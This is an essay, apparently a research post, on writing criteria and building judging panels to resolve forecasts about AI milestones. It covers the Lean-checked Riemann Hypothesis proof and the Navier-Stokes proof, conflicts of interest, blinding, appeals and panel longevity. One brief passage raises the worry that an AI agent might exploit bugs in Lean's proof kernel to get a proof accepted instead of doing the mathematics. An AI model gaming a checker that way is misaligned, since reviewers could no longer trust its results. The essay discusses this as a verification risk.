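The Riemann proof has barely started this process. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code and no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Even if a suitable journal had published the proof the day it was released, Clay could not award a prize before 20 November 2028. Clay can relax its conditions for a suitable outlet if experts advise that a solution is probably correct, but its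 rules make no similar exception to the two-year wait.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) called the announcement historic but defended the institute's slow process, explaining that its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. This policy is sensible for a mathematics prize, because people want to learn from a proof as well as know that it is right, but it is a poor way to date an AI capability, since a proof can be correct for years before anyone understands it.

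### A standard of proof for the Riemann result

A faster standard is available because Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained an expert-checked formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof itself.

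Torres notes that eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions corresponding to these checks. This is a good example of setting a test before anyone knows which result it will be used to judge. Checking the theorem's statement matters as much as checking the steps of the proof, because a computer can verify a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

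Using more than one checking program is also important. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models helped people find a short burst of bugs during 2026 in Lean's kernel, the small program that approves proofs, and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, although Breitner had not seen one try without being asked. Two of the checkers that approved the Riemann proof, including one he wrote, come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

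A panel on AI could adopt these checks and drop the two-year wait. It would still need specialists to read the argument when nobody has written a formal proof. Few other AI milestones can be checked as conclusively, so the criteria for a question about legal work or scientific judgment should specify how sure the judges must be before they answer yes.

### Separating human and AI contributions

The Lean checks show that the proof is correct but not who thought of it. The best public evidence of that is Alpöge's note, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge writes that he and Claude worked, at his direction, on combining two ideas from a simpler setting, and that he guided them to the right place to apply the combination. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. In one step that he expected to astonish mathematicians,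 Claude proposed repeating a construction called a theta lift about √X times, where X is the length of the sum of prime-number terms under study.

On this account, Claude clearly did more than routine calculation, but Alpöge supplied ideas specific to the problem. Torres summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. AI therefore seems to have assisted substantially but not solved the problem alone. A panel should still look at the working records, since Alpöge's employer makes Claude and people don't always remember where an idea came from.

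LEAP already has a test for assistance. It is met if five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field would agree that the AI-assisted part is "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI". Mayland expected some people to interpret this more liberally than others. Three points need tightening:

- The published explanation doesn't specify whether all five must agree or only a majority, which is much easier to obtain.
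- People might eventually find almost any proof without AI, so the test needs a time limit. Ten years would be reasonable for problems that have been open for decades.
- "Without the AI" could mean without that model or without any model. If a rival company's system would have found the same step a month later, the first reading gives no and the second gives yes.

The mathematicians should also judge the AI's contribution to this proof, not whether people could have proved the theorem another way. On the day Alpöge announced his result, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft of a different proof by Alessandro Masullo. Readers soon reported problems with it. If Masullo had succeeded, people would have had a proof without Claude, but Claude's steps in Alpöge's proof would have been just as original.

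The criteria must also define what counts as the system. A developer may use thousands of copies of a model, several different models and ordinary mathematical software. It makes sense for this question to count any combination of AI systems, because the aim is to learn what AI as a whole can do. A question about general intelligence needs a narrower boundary. Marcus and Brundage rule out using ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring, since a person would also need to see some films before writing a good screenplay.

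### Cost, reliability and untried abilities

A cost limit can decide whether an achievement counts. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used up to 10,000 AI agents at once for about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. This would exceed the Marcus–Brundage limit of roughly $1 million, which is only a suggestion to the judges. LEAP's definition of AGI instead sets the limit at five times the cost of equivalent human labour. Such limits are useful when a question is about whether AI can replace workers. A proof of a Millennium Prize Problem is valuable even if it is very expensive, so organisers should record its cost but not cap it.

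How much the criteria must say about reliability depends on the task. One correct proof is enough, however many attempts failed, because anyone can check it. For everyday work the number of failures matters, so a word such as "reliably" needs a figure. Marcus and Brundage later clarified their proof-conversion task by suggesting a test in which the system must convert all 20 of 20 papers correctly. This is a very high standard, since a system that converts 95% of papers correctly would pass only 36% of the time, and one that converts 99% would pass 82% of the time.

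Untried abilities are harder to judge. Judges of the Marcus–Brundage bet may have to decide whether AI could have done something that nobody attempted. The most convincing way to find out is to try it, but testing all ten tasks at the suggested limit would cost $10 million and take 100 person-weeks, far more than the bet is worth. The judges will probably have to rely on cheaper tests and their own opinions. For the Millennium question, untried abilities should not count, because the only way to establish that a system could have proved the Riemann hypothesis is to get it to produce a proof.

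### Secret systems, dates and missing evidence

OpenAI has not released the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem. If a criterion requires public access to the system, as LEAP's definition of AGI does, the result doesn't count. For a mathematical milestone, it is better to require public access to the proof, because outsiders can check it without using the model.

The criteria also have to specify whether the milestone dates from discovery or from publication. A similar gap divided traders over Strategy's bitcoin sale. The Riemann proof has at least three possible dates. Mowshowitz reports that Alpöge's timeline ends on 16 November 2026, with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November, and the Lean community certified it the next day. A Clay prize would add a fourth date, at least two years later.

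Forecasters usually want to know when AI became able to do something, so the date of discovery is the better choice if a reliable record exists. Without one, a company could claim after the deadline that it had finished just before. The panel should accept an earlier date only with a record made at the time, such as an independently timestamped copy. The panel also needs a cutoff date for evidence, or a secret result revealed decades later could reopen the question.

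Finally, the criteria need a default for evidence that never appears. A fair default depends on what is missing. If nobody has produced a proof, the answer should be no. If the proof is sound but only the developer's records could show how much people helped, the developer should not get credit for the AI working without help until it provides those records. Always answering "no" would be simpler, but it would let a company that has bet against a milestone win by hiding its records. Always answering "undecided" would leave too many questions open, because some document is usually missing.

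### A model criterion

Here is a version of LEAP's question that puts these choices into words:

> By 31 December 2030, will AI have solved, or substantially assisted in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem?
>
> *Purpose.* This question tests whether AI can contribute new ideas to some of the hardest problems in mathematics.
>
> 1. The result must prove or disprove the Clay Mathematics Institute's official statement of a problem that was open on 1 January 2025. Progress on a related problem does not count.
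> 2. Two independent specialists must confirm that the proof addresses the official statement. They must also confirm every step, unless three independently written programs have checked a formal version. A Clay prize is not required.
> 3. Any AI system or group of AI systems working together counts, whether or not the public can use it. Software that only carries out steps chosen by a person does not count as AI.
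> 4. AI solved the problem if people gave it no ideas specific to the problem beyond the official statement and published work.
> 5. AI substantially assisted if it originated a step the proof depends on, and at least four of the five judges consider that step original, important and unlikely to have been found within ten years without any AI.
> 6. There is no limit on cost or failed attempts. An ability that nobody has used to produce a proof does not count.
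> 7. The milestone date is when the proof was completed, if a record made at the time shows this, and otherwise when it was published. The proof must be public by 31 December 2032.
> 8. If nobody can check a proof, the answer is no. If a developer withholds records of human help, the panel may find that AI assisted but not that it solved the problem.

The first clause follows Clay's rules, which exclude papers on closely related questions and accept a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in either direction. The fifth uses LEAP's wording and fills the three gaps.

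Even careful criteria will miss something. Kapor and Kurzweil wrote detailed rules but did not say how many trials a computer has to win. Rereading the criteria may not reveal the gaps, since the models Wen and colleagues tested could barely predict disputes from a market's rules alone. The best model recognised only about a third of the disputed markets, and GPT-4o did worse than guessing.

Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting ambiguity, but organisers still shouldn't assume that a longer text will prevent disputes. They should also invite questions before the deadline and publish their answers, as Marcus and Brundage did when a mathematician raised concerns about their proof-conversion task. (Their clarification still left one page limit "TBA".)

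### Instructions for the judges

The judges need instructions for the cases that the criteria don't cover. These could fit on one page:

> 1. Read the criterion and the evidence file on your own. Record your vote, your confidence and the clause that decided it before you talk to the other judges.
> 2. Decide three points separately: whether the proof is sound, what the AI contributed, and when it did so.
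> 3. Follow the wording where it is clear, even if you would have written it differently. You may not change a number or a date.
> 4. Where the wording allows two answers, choose the one that better fits the stated purpose, and explain why.
> 5. If a record you need is missing, ask its owner for it once and allow 60 days. Then apply clause 8.
> 6. After discussion, vote again in private. Four votes out of five decide the question in either direction. Otherwise, return "undecided" and publish the votes.

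The third and fourth instructions limit the judges' discretion without removing it. For example, a judge can decide whether a new kind of software counts as AI, but can't extend the deadline for a proof that arrived a week late. Forecasters still have to predict how the judges will rule on some points, but they know which points those are.

Under this criterion, the Riemann proof is sound because it passed the Lean checks and experts had vetted the formal statement. Alpöge contributed ideas specific to the problem, so AI did not solve it alone. If the panel accepts his description of Claude's steps, AI substantially assisted. The date is 16 November 2026 if he can provide a record from that day, and 20 November otherwise.

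### Two borderline cases

The Navier–Stokes result is a harder test of the clauses on human help. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, both written out and in Lean, that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down. The Pioneer reports that OpenAI established the two of Clay's four versions of the problem that amount to a disproof. The company doesn't plan to claim the prize, but that doesn't affect the panel's judgment.

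The dispute is about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude. He said OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI replied that its researchers and agents saw none of that work before its public release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But the company could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

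If the model reached the proof from published work alone, AI solved the problem. If an important idea came from the pair's unpublished drafts, people gave the model specific help, even if unintentionally. Under Clause 8, the panel cannot find that AI solved the problem until OpenAI provides its prompts and relevant training records. The panel could still find that AI substantially assisted if four judges agree that the model originated an important step. The answer to the main question would then be yes, and the milestone would be dated 8 September 2026 or a few days earlier, before the Riemann proof.

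In the second case, from August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis without proving the hypothesis itself. A judge with broad discretion might have called this substantial assistance, especially after the full proof appeared three months later. Under clause 1, this progress doesn't count by itself. If the November proof depends on the August work, that work is evidence of AI's contribution, but the milestone is still dated to November because no complete proof existed before then.

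This case also shows a gap in clause 3 of the draft. Alpöge's timeline begins with a mathematical result that OpenAI announced on 6 October. If his proof depends on that result, part of the AI contribution came from another company's model, and it isn't clear that the two systems were "working together" as the clause requires. The stated purpose suggests that both should count, since the question is about AI in general. Organisers could add "or building on one another's published results" to the clause before anyone makes a forecast.

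## Conflicts of interest, recusal, blinding and accountability

Careful criteria give little protection if a judge profits from one of the answers. OpenAI and Microsoft had this problem for years because billions of dollars in their partnership depended on a ruling about whether AGI existed. They tried several ways of making that ruling before giving up on it in April 2026.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. OpenAI's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's charter defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A system that excelled at science but couldn't do most ordinary jobs might fit only the first description.

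OpenAI later published a rule, quoted in Fortune (2024), that its own board "determines when we've attained AGI" and that Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. OpenAI therefore had a stake in the question it was deciding, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried it would declare AGI prematurely.

A profit figure offered a more objective test. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 report on an undisclosed 2023 agreement under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* says this was in addition to the requirement to outperform people at most valuable work.

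Profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because a very capable system earns little if competitors sell something similar. If the contract required only the ability to earn $100 billion, somebody also had to judge whether a system that had not yet earned that much could do so. OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI had a strong reason to want the panel to confirm AGI, while Microsoft had reasons to want it to withhold confirmation, although its 27% stake in OpenAI also gave it an interest in the company's success.

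Under the announced terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. It could reject a premature claim, but it could not find that AGI had arrived if OpenAI chose not to declare it.

Microsoft and OpenAI never disclosed who would sit on the panel. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* says that they would appoint the experts themselves and had published neither criteria nor a definition. The announcement also left out how members would vote, what conflicts would disqualify them, whether they would publish reasons and whether either company could appeal. Without those details, outsiders could not check the claim that the panel was "independent". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that OpenAI's leaders similarly put off defining their goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, saying they would define it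 at the time.

In February 2026, a joint statement from OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but disclosed neither. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, which a report cited by GeekWire puts at $38 billion. Willison concludes that the AGI clause no longer applies. The panel is not known to have issued a verdict.

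The change mattered within months. According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), a reporter asked Greg Brockman at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. Brockman replied that AGI no longer had a contractual trigger attached, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Under the previous terms, a formal yes would have sent the question to the panel.

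If two companies only need to divide revenue, they can sensibly replace a disputed milestone with a date and a sum of money. That doesn't work for a forecasting question, because its organisers want a verdict on whether the milestone was reached.

### What a judge may have at stake

Equity is the easiest stake to measure. Suppose a judge owns $2 million of shares in an AI company, and a finding that its system is AGI would raise the shares' value by 5%. She would gain $100,000, probably far more than her fee for judging. A bet on the question creates the same conflict. Employment is harder to value, because a judge with no shares may still hope to work for the company next year.

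Grants can bias academics and staff at non-profits. A researcher whose funder is mainly concerned about AI catastrophes may find it awkward to rule that the danger was small. Judges who have made public forecasts also have a reputation to protect. One who wrote in 2026 that AGI would arrive by 2035 would be grading her own forecast. AI research is also a small field, so judges will often know the forecasters as friends, former colleagues or rivals.

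Some judges will have no financial interest to disclose but will still want AI to look safe or dangerous. A campaigner for stricter laws may hope to find that a company's 5% estimate of catastrophe was far too low, while an engineer who has spent a career building AI systems may hope to find it too high.

The same stake can bias a judge in opposite directions on different questions. An AI company's employee might favour a generous verdict on what its system can do and a low estimate of the harm it could cause. Organisers should therefore check each judge for conflicts on every question.

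Professional training doesn't reliably protect judges from these pressures. In 2013, Murrie and colleagues published an experiment in which they paid about a hundred forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders' files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Those who thought the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores on average. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so the difference can't have come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them.

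### Exclude them, balance them or hear them as witnesses

The people who know most about an AI system are usually those who built it, and they also have the most at stake. If a panel must decide what an unreleased model could do in 2033, nearly everyone with direct knowledge will have worked for its developer or been paid to test it. Organisers can exclude these people, balance them with people who have opposing interests, or hear their evidence without giving them a vote.

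A simple calculation shows what each choice costs. Suppose judges estimate a probability, and an outsider's estimate has no bias but a random error of 12 percentage points. An insider's random error is only 5 points, but her interests shift her estimate by 10 points in one direction. If outsiders can question insiders, their random error falls to 8 points, but they pick up 2 points of the insiders' bias. The typical error of four judges' average is √(b² + s²/4), where b is the average bias and s is one judge's random error:

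| Panel of four | Average bias | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders only | 0 | 6.0 points |
| Insiders who all lean the same way | 10 | 10.3 points |
| Two insiders leaning each way | 0 | 2.5 points |
| Three insiders leaning one way and one leaning the other | 5 | 5.6 points |
| Outsiders who question insiders | 2 | 4.5 points |

Perfectly balancing the panel gives by far the best result, because the panel keeps all the inside knowledge and the biases cancel. But organisers would have to know which way each judge leans and how far. With one misplaced judge, balance does worse than hearing insiders as witnesses. Kapor and Kurzweil could balance their committee because their bet has two sides and each man names a member. A question about AI risk may involve several companies, their critics and a government, with no obvious way to balance them.

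Excluding insiders works better when outsiders are plentiful. With invented figures, nine outsiders with the same random error would have a typical error of 4 points, slightly lower than that of four outsiders who question insiders. But adding outsiders won't help if only insiders know the deciding fact.

For most AI questions, insiders should probably be witnesses. They can explain what a test measured or where to find a record, and the judges can ask for supporting documents. Witnesses should disclose their stakes, and the panel should call witnesses from competing companies where it can. Written testimony is preferable because it lets others point out what a witness left out.

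### Graded disclosure in arbitration

Companies that go to arbitration choose private judges, often from a small group of specialists who have worked with one another for years. Banning every connection would leave few people to choose from, so the International Bar Association sorts connections by seriousness. Its current guidelines (IBA, 2024) treat situations on the Red List as conflicts of interest. Arbitrators must disclose situations on the Orange List, which may raise doubts about their impartiality, depending on the facts. Situations on the Green List create neither a conflict nor the appearance of one.

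Cooley's *International Bar Association Publishes 2024 Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest* explains that an arbitrator should decline a case if her conflict is on the non-waivable part of the Red List. If it is on the waivable part, she can continue if the parties expressly agree. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *International Bar Association Publishes Revisions to Guidelines on Conflicts of Interest*, the underlying test is whether a reasonable third person who knew the facts would have justifiable doubts about her impartiality. This test doesn't require proof that she is actually biased.

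An AI panel could adapt the lists like this:

| List | What the judge does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red, non-waivable | Withdraws | Has a bet on the question, owns shares in a company under review, or made one of the forecasts |
| Red, waivable | Withdraws unless an independent officer publicly approves | Left the company less than three years ago, or is a close friend of a forecaster |
| Orange | Discloses, and others have 30 days to object | Has a grant from a group that campaigns on AI, or published a forecast on a related question |
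| Green | Nothing | Uses the company's products, or has written about AI in general terms |

The independent officer is necessary because thousands of people may have made forecasts on a question, and organisers can't ask each of them to waive a conflict, as they could if there were only two parties.

Another of the IBA's rules would be useful unchanged. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that parties now count as knowing whatever a reasonable enquiry would have uncovered. A company that could easily have discovered a judge's conflict in 2039 therefore can't wait until it loses in 2040 to object. The IBA also warns that its lists can't cover every situation and lets its general standards override them. An AI panel needs the same safeguard, since by 2040 people may have financial interests that nobody has thought of yet.

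Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. In a 2005 experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A panel should therefore use disclosure to decide who withdraws, and not assume that it removes the bias.

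### The traders who rule on defaults

Financial markets have tried balance on a large scale. A credit default swap works like insurance on a borrower's debt, in which one side pays a regular fee and the other pays out if the borrower defaults. Since 2009, committees of firms that trade these contracts have decided whether a default has happened. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, an industry body, set up the committees.

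The rules don't allow recusals. NZ Herald reports that a firm that abstains twice during its term loses its seat. In one case, someone asked the committee to recuse the hedge fund Elliott Management, but Elliott stayed and joined the yes vote. People at member firms said almost every vote involved conflicts, and that if every conflicted firm withdrew, there might be nobody left to decide.

A high voting threshold is supposed to make up for members' conflicts of interest. ISDA (2012) describes committees of 15 member firms, 12 of which must agree before the committee can rule that a default has occurred. Suppose six firms would profit from a yes, six would profit from a no, and three have no position. If the first six persuade all three neutral firms, they still have only nine votes. They need at least three firms to vote against their own interests, which is unlikely unless the evidence is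 strong.

If neither answer gets 80% of the votes, the question goes to outside reviewers. The committees still use this procedure. Jones Day (2025) describes an external panel's ruling of 15 December 2025 on when restructuring a debt counts as a default. *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults* lists the voting threshold, the outside review and the public voting records as the system's main protections.

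The industry has gradually made its committees more independent. ISDA (2016) announced that every member firm would need written policies on who makes its decisions, how it manages conflicts and what records it keeps, and that the people who vote would have to be independent of business lines such as credit trading and lending. According to Mondaq, an independent review in 2024 proposed having up to three independent members on each committee, one of them as chair, and letting a simple majority send a question to an independent panel. *Strengthening DC Governance* (ISDA, 2025) reports that the committees voted to create a separate body to oversee how they are run.

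The review described the committees as accurate, but ISDA (2024) had asked the reviewers not to examine the substance of any decision. The review is therefore weak evidence that balancing interests leads to correct verdicts.

Balancing interests would probably work less well for AI. Every credit default swap has a buyer and a seller, so the market as a whole has equal interests on each side, but AI experts' interests may not be evenly split. If 12 of 15 judges work for companies that would benefit from a finding of AGI, an 80% threshold gives no protection because those 12 can meet it alone. The outside review is the more useful part to copy, especially if a minority of judges can demand it.

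### The UN's limits on membership

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel summarises research for governments and does not judge forecasts, but it needs many of the same experts as a panel that does. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation, and none can be UN employees. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests.

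The limit of two means no company or country can have more than 5% of the seats. But ten members from five competing AI companies would satisfy it, and all ten might prefer a report that made AI look safe. An adjudication panel should therefore also limit the share of judges from the industry as a whole. Approval by the Assembly gives the panel a public mandate, but it also makes appointments political. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the first members.

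### What to hide from the judges

Some conflicts matter less if judges don't know whom their verdict will help. Blinding means withholding information that could bias judges. Organisers often can't hide the outcome, but they may be able to hide who made a forecast, what probability the forecaster gave and who has money at stake.

Studies of peer review provide good evidence that authors' names affect reviewers' judgments. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin assigned four reviewers to each paper at a 2017 computer-science conference and showed the authors' names to two of them. Seeing the names raised the odds of a favourable recommendation by about 60% for famous authors and roughly doubled them for authors at top companies. In 2022, Huber and colleagues sent reviewers the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name,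 23% recommended rejection, compared with 65% of those who saw only the co-author's and 48% of those who saw neither.

A panel that knows a forecast came from a leading AI lab may judge it more favorably. Removing the lab's name won't always hide the source, because the forecast may be famous or rely on data that only one company has. But reviewers are worse at guessing authors than many people assume. In a 2018 study of three software conferences, Le Goues and colleagues found that between 74% and 90% of reviews contained no correct guess.

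Panel judges should also write down their own range before they see the forecast probability. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals rolled loaded dice to set a prosecutor's sentencing demand, then decided on a sentence themselves. Those who rolled a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight. If a meaningless number can change a sentence that much, a company's published forecast of 5% could easily pull panel judges toward it.

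Timing also matters when money is at stake. Babcock and colleagues asked pairs of students to negotiate a settlement in a real lawsuit over a road accident. Of the pairs who learned their sides before reading the case, 28% failed to agree, compared with 6% of those who learned them afterwards. People seem to interpret evidence in their own favour as they read it, and find this hard to undo. Judges should therefore record how they interpret the criteria before anyone tells them which forecasters or companies would gain. This can't help a judge who already knows she owns shares in an affected company, so panels need recusal as well as blinding.

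Blinding can make recusal harder, because a judge who doesn't know who made a forecast can't disclose that the forecaster is her friend. A clerk with no vote could solve this by comparing the forecasters' names with the judges' disclosures and replacing any judge with a conflict. If the clerk doesn't tell a replaced judge the reason, she learns little about who made the forecast. After the judges submit their verdicts, the clerk can reveal the names and let them report any connection the check missed.

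### Reasons, dissents and appeals

A judge who has to explain a decision in public can't easily rely on a reason she would be embarrassed to state. The panel should publish the evidence it relied on, its reading of any disputed wording and the strongest argument it rejected. Dissenting judges should do the same. If two of five judges think a company concealed a safety failure, later readers will want to know, even though the majority disagreed.

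Appeals can create mistakes as well as correct them. Suppose a panel is right 90% of the time and every verdict goes to appeal. If the appeal body reverses 60% of the wrong verdicts and 2% of the right ones, accuracy rises to 94% (0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.6). If it instead reverses 10% of the right verdicts, accuracy falls to 87%.

Appeals should have narrow grounds, such as an undisclosed conflict, a clear misreading of the criteria or a document in the evidence file that the judges ignored. Judges who were not on the original panel should hear them, and the losing side should have a fixed period to file, perhaps 60 days. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees, which rule on credit defaults, also limit what can go to outside review. Their *Amendment to Section 4 (External Review)* (2020) lists the eligible kinds of question.

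### Open votes and pressure on judges

The credit-default committees publish each firm's vote under its name, as in Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees' *Determinations Committee Decision*, so outsiders can check votes against interests. Barron's found that UMA voters' decisions matched their bets, which it could discover only because a public blockchain recorded both. If a panel on AI publishes only vote totals, outsiders cannot check its members' votes against their interests.

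Open votes also make judges easier to pressure. An AI researcher who rules against a large company may worry about her next job, and a briber can check that a judge voted the way he paid her to. Public scrutiny can also make people more cautious in discussion. In 1993, members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee learned that the Fed would publish transcripts of their meetings with a five-year delay. Meade and Stasavage found that members voiced less disagreement afterwards. Hansen, McMahon and Prat also found signs of conformity, but less experienced members seemed to prepare more thoroughly.

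A panel could publish the votes and written reasons at once under labels such as "Judge 3", and reveal the names later. An independent auditor would receive the names immediately and check them against the judges' shares, employers and bets. The labels would protect judges only partly, because a unanimous vote reveals how each judge voted, and on a small panel colleagues may recognise someone's writing. A delay of about five years would outlast most job offers and grant applications, and most of the judges would still be around to answer questions about their votes.

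## Keeping a panel alive for decades

A plan to name the judges five years after a verdict works only if somebody is still there to name them. A panel due to sit in 2040 or later can fail because its members die or leave, its host closes, or its money runs out. It can also fail while still meeting, if members choose successors who think like them or if people gradually change what they mean by the question. The AI Forecasting Resolution Council left no known verdict, although it needed only volunteers and about one meeting a quarter.

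Losing members is the easiest failure to predict. Suppose five judges agree in 2026 to sit in 2040, and each has a 5% chance every year of dying, retiring or losing interest. On average, only 2.4 will be available in 2040, and there is a 3% chance that all five will be.

### The odds that a host survives

If a host organisation has a 3% chance of closing each year, its chance of lasting 25 years is 0.97²⁵, or 47%. Adding an independent backup with the same risk means the panel loses its home only if both close, which has a 28% chance (0.53²). The chance that at least one survives is therefore 72%. The table extends this to other dates, including 2100, the deadline for LEAP's question about AGI:

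| Arrangement | To 2040 (14 years) | 25 years | To 2100 (74 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 65% | 47% | 10% |
| One host and one backup | 88% | 72% | 20% |
| Two hosts, replacing either one within a year of its closing | 99% | 98% | 94% |

A backup host chosen in 2026 and then forgotten will probably have closed by 2100. If the surviving host always recruits a replacement, the panel ends only when both hosts close in the same year, and the chance of that is about 1 in 1,100. The hosts should therefore check on each other every year, and each should keep a full copy of the evidence file.

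These figures assume that the hosts close for unrelated reasons. If one percentage point of the 3% came from events that would close both, such as the loss of a shared funder, the chance that at least one original host lasts 25 years would fall from 72% to 65%, and the chance with replacements from 98% to 77%. Two institutes that depend on the same AI company's donations would therefore be a poor choice of hosts.

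The 3% is only an illustration, and a long history doesn't guarantee a low risk. Barings, a British bank, had operated for 233 years when one trader's losses destroyed it in 1995 (The National, *Judge resolves dispute over former bankers efforts to pay UK national debt*, 2022).

### Choosing successors

Letting members choose their own successors is the simplest method, because it needs no other institution. The Swedish Academy, which awards the Nobel Prize in Literature, has filled its own vacancies since the eighteenth century. It did not elect a woman until 1914. In 2018 several members stopped participating over its handling of a scandal, leaving ten active members when the rules required twelve to elect anyone. Members could not formally resign, so the king of Sweden had to change the rules before the Academy could replace those who had left.

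A panel that chooses its own new members can also lose dissent quickly. Suppose six of a panel's ten members read a question strictly and four read it loosely. If one random member leaves each year and the majority always picks a strict reader as the replacement, the panel will have on average 1.4 loose readers after ten years.

An outside appointing body can prevent this, as long as it keeps making appointments. NBER's president appoints the members of the recession-dating committee, though the committee kept the same chair for 46 years. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard trade disputes between governments, needed every member of the organisation to agree to each appointment. From 2017 the United States blocked new appointments. By 11 December 2019 only one of the body's seven seats was filled, and it needed three members to hear a case.

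The Appellate Body's members had staggered terms, which slowed its collapse but could not prevent it. Staggering is better at stopping one government or director from replacing everyone at once. Each of the seven governors of the US Federal Reserve has a 14-year term, and one term ends every two years, so a president should fill four seats in eight years. Barack Obama appointed seven in his eight years because governors often leave early. A panel on AI questions with long terms would probably have the same problem.

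Another method is to give seats to whoever holds certain offices. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations weather agency, did this when it set up a system for judging weather records. WMO's *World Weather & Climate Extremes Archive* describes the 2006 plan for a committee mainly of officials from WMO's Commission for Climatology, including its chair and its rapporteur for climate extremes. When an official left, the next holder of the post would automatically take the seat.

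The commission no longer exists. According to WMO's *Evaluation process*, the rapporteur now belongs to a different commission and helps assemble a new group of experts for each record. This has widened participation considerably. PreventionWeb's *Chronicling hottest coldest windiest and rainiest weather* lists more than 100 scientists from over 40 countries on more than 30 committees. But Randall Cerveny of Arizona State University led the archive from its start in 2007 and was still the rapporteur in late 2023, so the system is largely untested without him.

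A random draw makes the result harder to rig. From 1268 until their republic fell in 1797, the nobles of Venice chose their head of state through alternating rounds of lots and votes, so that no family could know who the final electors would be. But the lots could only select from the city's Great Council, which stopped admitting most new families in 1297. Deciding which experts enter an AI panel's pool gives more lasting influence than running the draw.

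A combination would probably work best. An outside body could approve a pool of qualified people, and a clerk could draw three of the panel's nine judges from it every three years. If the outside body stopped cooperating, the clerk would keep filling seats from the last approved pool. Sitting judges could comment on the pool but not vote on it.

### Trusts, endowments and the courts

A trust keeps the panel's money separate from its host's. Trustees hold the money for a stated purpose, and if a trustee goes bankrupt, its creditors normally can't take the trust's money. In 1928 Gaspard Farrer, a retired partner of Barings, used a trust to give Britain about £500,000, which was to grow until it could pay off the whole national debt. Barings was the first trustee of the National Fund, as the trust was known. Serle Court's *Attorney General v Zedra Fiduciary Services Ltd* explains that Barclays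 took over after Barings collapsed, then sold its trust business to Zedra. By January 2022 the fund was worth about £600 million.

The fund grew faster than the national debt it was meant to repay, rising from 0.007% of the debt in 1928 to 0.026% in 2020 (Lewison 2023, *Zedra Fiduciary Services (UK) Limited v H.M. Attorney General*). Even so, a High Court judge called the chance of its ever paying off the whole debt "vanishingly small".

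Courts in England and Wales can redirect a charity's money in such cases, a power known as cy-près. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, they can do so when nobody can carry out the original purpose, or when it no longer provides a suitable and effective use for the money. When they choose a new purpose, they must consider the spirit of the gift, how close the new purpose is to the old one, and whether it would be suitable and effective today.

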